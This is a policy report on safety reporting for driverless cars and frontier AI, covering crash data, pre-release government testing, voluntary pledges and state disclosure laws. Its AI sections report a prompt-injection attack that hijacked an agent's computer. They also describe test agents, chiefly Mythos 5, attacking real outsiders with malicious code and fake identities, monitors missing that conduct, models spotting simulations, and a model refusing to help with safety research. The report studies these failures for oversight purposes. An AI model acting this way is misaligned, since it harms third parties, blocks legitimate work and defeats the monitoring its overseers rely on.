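On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. If so, the General Order did not require a report on any of these events, and they would not have changed Waymo's 82% figure.

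In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Six weeks earlier, the agency had turned down a proposal to collect reports of near misses. A car that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without hitting anyone, so a standard based only on crash reports would miss one of the main complaints about driverless cars.

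### Why engineers guard their crash data

Companies hold far richer records than they file: video, sensor data, near misses, and the moments when a safety driver had to take over. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people who work with such records why companies share so little of this data. The participants came from twelve organisations, half in the traditional car industry and half specialising in automated driving. Most were engineers or researchers, and one was a professor. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, interviewed each by video for 50 to 90 minutes in 2023, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

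All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area kept driving the same streets to collect the same data. They did not see privacy as much of an obstacle, though earlier research had treated it as a major one. Most already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

The participants worried more about what a competitor could learn. A company's choice of which events to save reveals how it defines danger. The format and labels give clues to its sensors and machine-learning models, and a collection of failures shows where the system is weak. The records can also raise questions of legal liability, such as when they show a driver looking at a phone. Finding the dangerous moments in large amounts of ordinary driving data is expensive, so companies regard the result as property. "The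 data is the new gold," one participant said. None of the participants reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles.

The twelve participants were recruited through personal contacts, so they cannot represent the industry, and they included no lawyers or executives, who often decide what a company discloses. Their belief that crash data gives a company an edge is not proof that it does, but it fits how the companies behave. It also suggests a limit to anonymous reporting, since a rival can learn from a report even without the company's name on it.

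Sandhaus and colleagues therefore propose separating knowledge that should be public from knowledge that companies may keep private. For example, companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared virtual platform without revealing how their software handles them. Universities could act as intermediaries. Standard safety assessments and help with the cost of preparing data could make sharing more attractive. The researchers also want policymakers to write mandates that balance safety against competition.

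The virtual platform is the most promising of these ideas for anyone writing tests. One participant's team had learned to treat a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision, and suspected that other teams had not. Any company could simulate a pedestrian lying in front of the car after another vehicle has hit her, which is close to what happened to the woman in San Francisco. Sharing this scenario would reveal nothing about anyone's model.

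### From reports to rules

The reports have mostly led to investigations. By late 2024, NHTSA had used them in inquiries into crashes involving six companies, according to Engadget. An investigation can end in a recall, which fixes one company's product. Examples of the reports changing a standard are much harder to find.

UL, a safety-testing and standards organisation, published UL 4600, the best-known American standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles, in April 2020. This was more than a year before NHTSA's order, so the standard cannot have been based on the crash reports that the order made compulsory. UL 4600 is a voluntary consensus standard. Under it, the developerProduces a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists hazards that the argument has to address, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

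A developer might claim, for instance, that its car recognises people lying on the road. It would support the claim with test results and choose an indicator to watch in service, such as the number of missed detections per million miles. If the indicator rises above the expected level, the claim has failed and the developer has to revise the argument or the car. The developer has the mileage data needed for this, which NHTSA does not collect. The weakness is that the developer also writes the argument. Philip Koopman, UL 4600's main author, later drew lessons for the industry from the Cruise crash. He relied on the investigation that Cruise published after the scandal, which contained much more than NHTSA's short form has room for.

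The United Nations has now made the safety case part of an international rule. On 24 June 2026 its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's management of safety and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to notes of the forum's March meeting published by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must

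- run a safety management system that auditors check,
- show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible,
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and
- monitor and report how it performs after release, with a recorder in each vehicle to preserve the data.

This list comes from WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The duty to keep reporting goes further than NHTSA's order in one important respect, because it covers performance on the road as well as crashes. How much further it goes will depend on what national authorities ask for.

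The forum held two votes on identical rules, because its members belong to two different treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. An official of the UN working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

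Some private data seems to have reached the drafters. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports a claim by China's industry ministry that China led the drafting of the core contents, shared data from testing and real-world use, and made dozens of technical proposals. The ministry has an interest in emphasising its own role, and it does not name any requirement that changed because of the data. Still, this is the kind of joint drafting that drug regulators and companies practise, and it probably contributed more knowledge to the regulation than the public crash files did.

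American rules are at an earlier stage. NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN draft and how it might affect domestic rules. On 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for safety, transparency and evaluation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The same day, it proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal if they still stop within the required distance.

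In July, in response to recent mishaps, the government was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The transport secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. On 30 July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards group to gather data for the first American performance standards, as Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes.

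By then NHTSA had been collecting crash reports for five years. It still needs a consortium to gather data, which suggests that crash reports contribute little to a performance standard when nobody knows how many miles the vehicles drove. The agency also plans to make the General Order a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to ask for mileage.

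## Government testing of AI models before release

Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, try to find an AI model's failures before its public release. NHTSA, by contrast, learns how a driverless car fails after it has failed on the road. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to take part, so their testing depends on what companies are willing to hand over and on continued support from the two governments.

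### What developers hand over

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American agreements in August 2024, promising the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its purpose. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute's new tasks included helping companies develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that an agency acting as the industry's main point of contact would listen less to academics and civil society.

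Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified facilities.

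Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a public chatbot refuses to help break into a network, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the request. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards.

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. When it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, the company supplied models with some protections removed, prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal guidance on what counts as a violation. The testers could switch individual safeguards on and off and read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This access let them see which safeguard had failed, while an outsider attacking the finished product would see only whether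 the attack worked.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What developers give | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | The same, and in some tests the model's full written reasoning |
| What they get back | Reports of flaws, and tests that draw on government expertise | Reports of flaws, and joint work on fixing them |
| What the public sees | Announcements, developers' own accounts, and assessment reports until June 2026 | Papers, incident reports and developers' own accounts |

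Confidentiality is the developers' main protection, and in the United States a freedom-of-information request would probably not override it. Neither institute can fine a company or stop a release, which should also make it easier for developers to be open with them.

### Flaws that testers found

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and learned how its parts fitted together. The team then attacked the released version in July 2025 and found two new security flaws. The team first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but on further analysis it combined them with a trick that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. This attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the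 customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In the biological tests, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The company responded to some of them with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and extra training for the software that detects dangerous requests.

UK AISI has also tested whether models misbehave without anyone trying to make them. Anthropic gave it an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5, which it placed in simulated scenarios as a coding assistant inside an AI company. The institute found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging safety research, but the model often refused to help with such research.

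These are real improvements, but OpenAI chose which of its tests to write about, and a company has little reason to publicise a flaw it decided not to fix. NIST's count of 40 evaluations doesn't show how many found a serious problem or how many led to a fix. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. These documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found less or reported its findings in secret.

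### Two accounts of one failed test

In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing left a cybersecurity exercise and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The agents, which ran on seven models, had to find protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

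| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent had broken out of its sandbox, because all of them had open internet access.

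Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If the runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, and nine runs without misbehavior are compatible with a misbehavior rate of up to 28%.

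UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert on 28 July and published its account a week later. It accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring rather than any monitoring of the test itself. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this case and several companies' testing accidents that year had a lack of supervision in common.

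According to Gökmen (2026) in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*, Anthropic's first response stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions" of the test. The company and the institute then agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted copies. The two sides discussed their findings with each other but published separate analyses on the same day in October.

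Each analysis clarifies something the other leaves unclear. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the exercise from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Someone who read only this result might conclude that the problem was largely confined to one model.

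*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives UK AISI's account. The researchers took the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 was continuing, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model carry on in a simulation. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. When asked directly, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said this, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

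The accounts also give different impressions of how easily a company could catch such conduct. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct at once, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in an earlier incident, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified. Both statements can be true because they concern different incidents, but a customer deciding how far to rely on monitoring would want to know about both.

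UK AISI was investigating its own accident and Anthropic was investigating its own product, so each had a reason to judge itself leniently. UK AISI is therefore giving the transcripts to METR, an independent testing organisation, for a third review.

### From an accident to a test method

Because of the accident, UK AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute is also introducing checks that the intended route to a solution works, and live monitoring that can block an agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

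It also led to a new test. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe 100 scenarios modelled on the July accident and similar cases at AI companies. Each scenario gives an agent a hard cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and the internet seems to be available by chance. Other AI models simulate everything the agent does, so it can't reach a real network or person. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and other models graded the results under human supervision.

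OpenAI let the institute run this test on GPT-6 Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the final stage of an attack, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour in ordinary use.

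They then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct, runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A standard for this kind of test would therefore have to specify the exact wording of the instructions. Otherwise, two laboratories could accurately report rates of 52% and 8% for the same model.

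A harder problem is that models may notice they are in a simulation. Souly and colleagues suspect that GPT-6 Astra made some of its attacks for this reason, since attacking a simulated person hurts nobody. Noticing the simulation can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays of the July accident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

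UK AISI used its privileged access to run models with their filters off, saw a failure it had not expected, built a test for it and published the method with sample scenarios. Another laboratory could build a similar test but not an exact copy, because the institute used an internal version of its simulation software. The test is not a standard, because no one has set a pass mark and no developer has to use it.

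In the United States, it is much harder to tell how pre-release testing has influenced guidance. CAISI had been testing leading companies' models for more than a year before it published its draft guidance in January 2026, and its staff surely learned something about testing from that work. But the guidance credits such work only in general terms, so readers cannot trace any particular recommendation to a test of an unreleased model.

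The international network of AI institutes has been more open about how testers improve their methods. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in procedure could change the results, as could techniques that make a model cheaper to run. A later exercise covered ten languages and compared human graders with an AI grader. The two sometimes disagreed, and the teams recommended testing the AI grader's instructions more thoroughly and giving human graders clearer guidelines.

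Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a grader that catches all of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers will produce a measured rate of about 6%. A grader that wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless answers will produce a rate of about 2%. Two competent laboratories using these graders could report rates that differ threefold for the same model, and more test runs would not close the gap.

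The network's 2026 guidance therefore treats scoring as part of the protocol. These lessons did not depend on privileged access, because anyone can download Llama 3.1. So far, no published standard can be shown to be based on what CAISI or UK AISI learned from a model that a developer gave them before release, although this access has led to repairs and at least one published test.

### What the White House can switch off

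An executive order of June 2026 provided for a classified benchmark and for voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before release. Developers can legally refuse access, and 30 days is a short time for difficult work. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found its flaws only after the product was released, and needed further analysis to realise that they were dangerous.

In the same month, the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related Anthropic model, Fable 5. Anthropic had to suspend access to both until the government lifted the controls at the end of June. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally made the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over.

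Even so, a developer may now wonder what else a bad test result could lead to. In the reporting inequality, q × L rises when the body that receives the information belongs to the department that can block the product. The FAA had the same problem with pilots' reports until NASA began receiving them instead.

CAISI has since become weaker and less visible. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. CAISI continued testing, but outsiders could no longer check its work or learn from it.

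Staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November. By then, the next director had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Critics told AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money. That is possible, but people writing standards need results that would have been the same under another president, and this arrangement makes it harder to be sure of that.

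More money would help CAISI. AP puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer also counts a government loan and puts the total at about $15 million, or roughly a sixth. Both figures imply a British budget of $80 to $90 million, though Britain has far fewer leading AI companies. A bill before Congress in the summer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make the agency harder to dismantle quietly, but developers could still decline to show it their models.

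British access to models before release also depended on Washington. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had withdrawn the request by October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI published the results of its GPT-6 Astra test on 28 September, so the request either came after that test or allowed exceptions. The US government was able to make the request without signing a contract with the developers or passing a law. UK AISI has more staff, more money and a better publishing record than CAISI, but these advantages did not protect its access.

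### Secret questions and public methods

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires questions and an answer key, and the key itself would be useful to a terrorist. Government specialists may know things about weapons that they can discuss only in a classified setting, and a benchmark without that knowledge would be worse. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of the next model's training data. Developers will more readily share a version of a model without safeguards if they trust the tester not to publish what it can do.

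The government can test models before release without keeping its methods or all its results secret. Nobody outside the government can repeat a classified benchmark, so if its automatic grader flags too many harmless answers, the error may stay in the results for years. The field has found many of its mistakes through public criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 UK AISI criticised published tests of whether models secretly pursue their own goals, finding that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. The researchers who had designed such tests defended them as demonstrations of what a model might do. This debate was possible only because both sides could read how the tests worked.

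Secrecy also hides the agency's own conduct. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter requiring executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Judge Ginsburg's dissent on the nuclear reports raised a related concern. The objection to secrecy is stronger for CAISI now that its staff reportedly answer to the White House.

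CAISI could keep the test questions, the answer key and any unfixed flaws secret. It could still publish the type of risk it tested, the version of the model, which safeguards were on, the number of runs and attempts, the scoring method and its error rate, and whether the developer fixed the flaws CAISI found. UK AISI already does much of this. It published some of its sandbox-escape scenarios and kept others private, and its paper on GPT-6 Astra gives failure rates and explains the grading without providing a usable attack.

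A second laboratory with security clearance could repeat the classified part of the test and report whether it got the same result. UK AISI is the obvious candidate, as long as the US government lets American developers keep showing it their unreleased models.

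## Promises and laws that make AI developers publish safety information

CAISI no longer publishes its assessments of AI models, so Americans who want to know how a new model might fail depend largely on what its developer tells them. Until recently, developers published such information only because they had promised to or saw an advantage in it. California law has required it since January 2026, and New York law will from 1 January 2027.

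### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, and report publicly what their models could and could not do. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises.

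In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. For example, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

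The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit with what the early signatories were already doing. If so, the scores are weak evidence of what signing changed.

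The results on information sharing are the most relevant to safety standards. All 16 companies had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, through which they could share information. Nine had published evidence of sharing information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, which they did under their testing agreements. Joining a consortium is much easier for a company than telling officials or competitors about its own model's failures.

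A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have briefed officials in private, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof. This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above two points out of three, the average could not exceed 21%.) Other scores are too generous, such as the 92% average for labelling AI-generated images and sound. That average was high partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

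Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model. Disclosure of less flattering information may have declined. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, models and users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition added new questions and companies.

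### Two pledges from the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then check the monitoring again, and a committee of the company's board will receive everyone's reports.

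Companies don't have to share any of these reports with outsiders. Under the accord, a bad audit goes only to the company's own directors, whereas INPO shows each nuclear plant's grade to the chief executives of all the utilities. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they could share some of their auditors' findings then.

The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test method, so clean audits at two companies may not mean the same thing. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs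 met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. In it, developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate those models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository, and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

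The repository is the most useful of these promises for anyone writing a test. A common format would force companies to answer the same questions, so readers could see whether two results measure the same thing.

The signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four civil society groups, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. This list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office by way of NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit reports, and xAI is also missing from the list. Britain's prime minister, Japan's prime minister and the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, but their countries are not on it either. (Some Canadian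 coverage names Japan as an endorser.)

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Google, Meta and xAI have promised audits, but the public may never see them. Microsoft has promised public results but has not committed to the accord's audits.

The Paris call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The record of the 2023 commitments supports his view. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, match what each company does, and let the public verify them. The repository could allow this verification if the signatories fill it.

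### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the two main American laws on what frontier developers must disclose, and much of their wording is identical. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is formally voluntary, but its safety chapter describes one way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. A developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets those duties. When the Code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

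The California column below follows the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York column follows the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act's duties have applied since August 2025 |
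| Published safety framework | Large developers, with a yearly review | Large developers, with a yearly review | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on each model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | In full to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed |
| Confidential report to the authority | Large developers: summaries of risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months | Large developers: the same | The full framework and model reports |
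| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against staff who handle the gravest risks; an anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the Act | Non-retaliation listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture; EU whistleblower law also applies |
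| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines. Illinois has since passed a law that does require independent audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

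Both the California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. More efficient training could let an equally capable model fall below these limits. California's legislators anticipated this and required a state agency to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions.

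The American and European rules also differ in who receives the details. In California, the public gets a framework and a summary of the test results, and the developer may redact both. The state gets incident reports and summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. Nobody outside the company automatically gets the complete results. The EU's AI Office receives the full report on each model, including random samples of what testers asked and what the model did. Officials can use these samples to check whether the developer graded its own test fairly. But the European public may see less than Californians do, because signatories need to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

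Both American laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

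Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project in July 2026. It hurt nobody, and it deceived the project's maintainer rather than Anthropic. A similar event at a developer would probably not be reportable under either law. NHTSA's crash reports have a similar gap. The EU's Code is broader here because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents even when nobody is hurt.

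SB 53's whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. This distinction could matter because many people outside the safety staff often know about a failure. For example, more than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a woman along the street.

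### Fines too small to change the calculation

The American fines are too small to satisfy the reporting inequality by themselves in the earlier example, where reporting a failure was worth $1 million to the company and carried an expected penalty of $5 million. If California were certain to discover the company's silence and impose the maximum fine of $1 million, reporting would be worth $2 million, which is still less than the expected penalty. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat offence would raise that value only to $4 million.

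The maximum European fine could persuade a company to report. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, it is $30 million, so a 14% chance of having to pay it would be enough to make reporting the better choice. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

The two states also make reporting less risky by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. Plaintiffs and competitors are therefore less likely to see the reports, but a court can still order a company to hand over its own files. Neither law gives those who report incidents the kind of waiver that American pilots get.

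### The first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 turned existing practices into legal requirements. According to the findings at the start of the law, the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A developer can meet the requirement to report on a new model by publishing the safety document, often called a system card, that it would have published anyway.

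A typical system card describes the tests the developer ran, the results, the safeguards and any outside testers. But Kaur's review of developers' public documents showed that they often give too little detail for comparisons.

SB 53 does not fix this, because it requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. It sets no common tests and does not require developers to state how many trials they ran. For example, developer A might run an escape test 50 times and see no escapes, while developer B runs it 3,000 times and sees three. Their summaries could accurately report that A's model never escaped and that B's sometimes did, which would make the more careful developer look worse. By the rule of three, however, A's true rate could be as high as 6%, while B's is very probably below 0.3%. Requiring both to publish the number of runs would remove much of the problem with almost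 no extra work.

New York's law is slightly more demanding than California's. A framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" matters such as risk thresholds and outside testing, while one in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, according to New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). New York has founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will help review the frameworks, and the office in charge of the law can add reporting requirements. The office could eventually use these powers to create a common format.

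The public cannot yet judge the confidential reporting that these laws require. California's first report on the incidents that developers have disclosed is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The figures will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may leave out the technical detail that a test designer needs to reproduce a failure. California can share individual reports with other state agencies and the federal government, so NIST could in principle receive them, but SB 53 does not provide for sharing them with the private organisations that write many standards.

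SB 53 also makes a developer's own framework enforceable, and the first public dispute under the law was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

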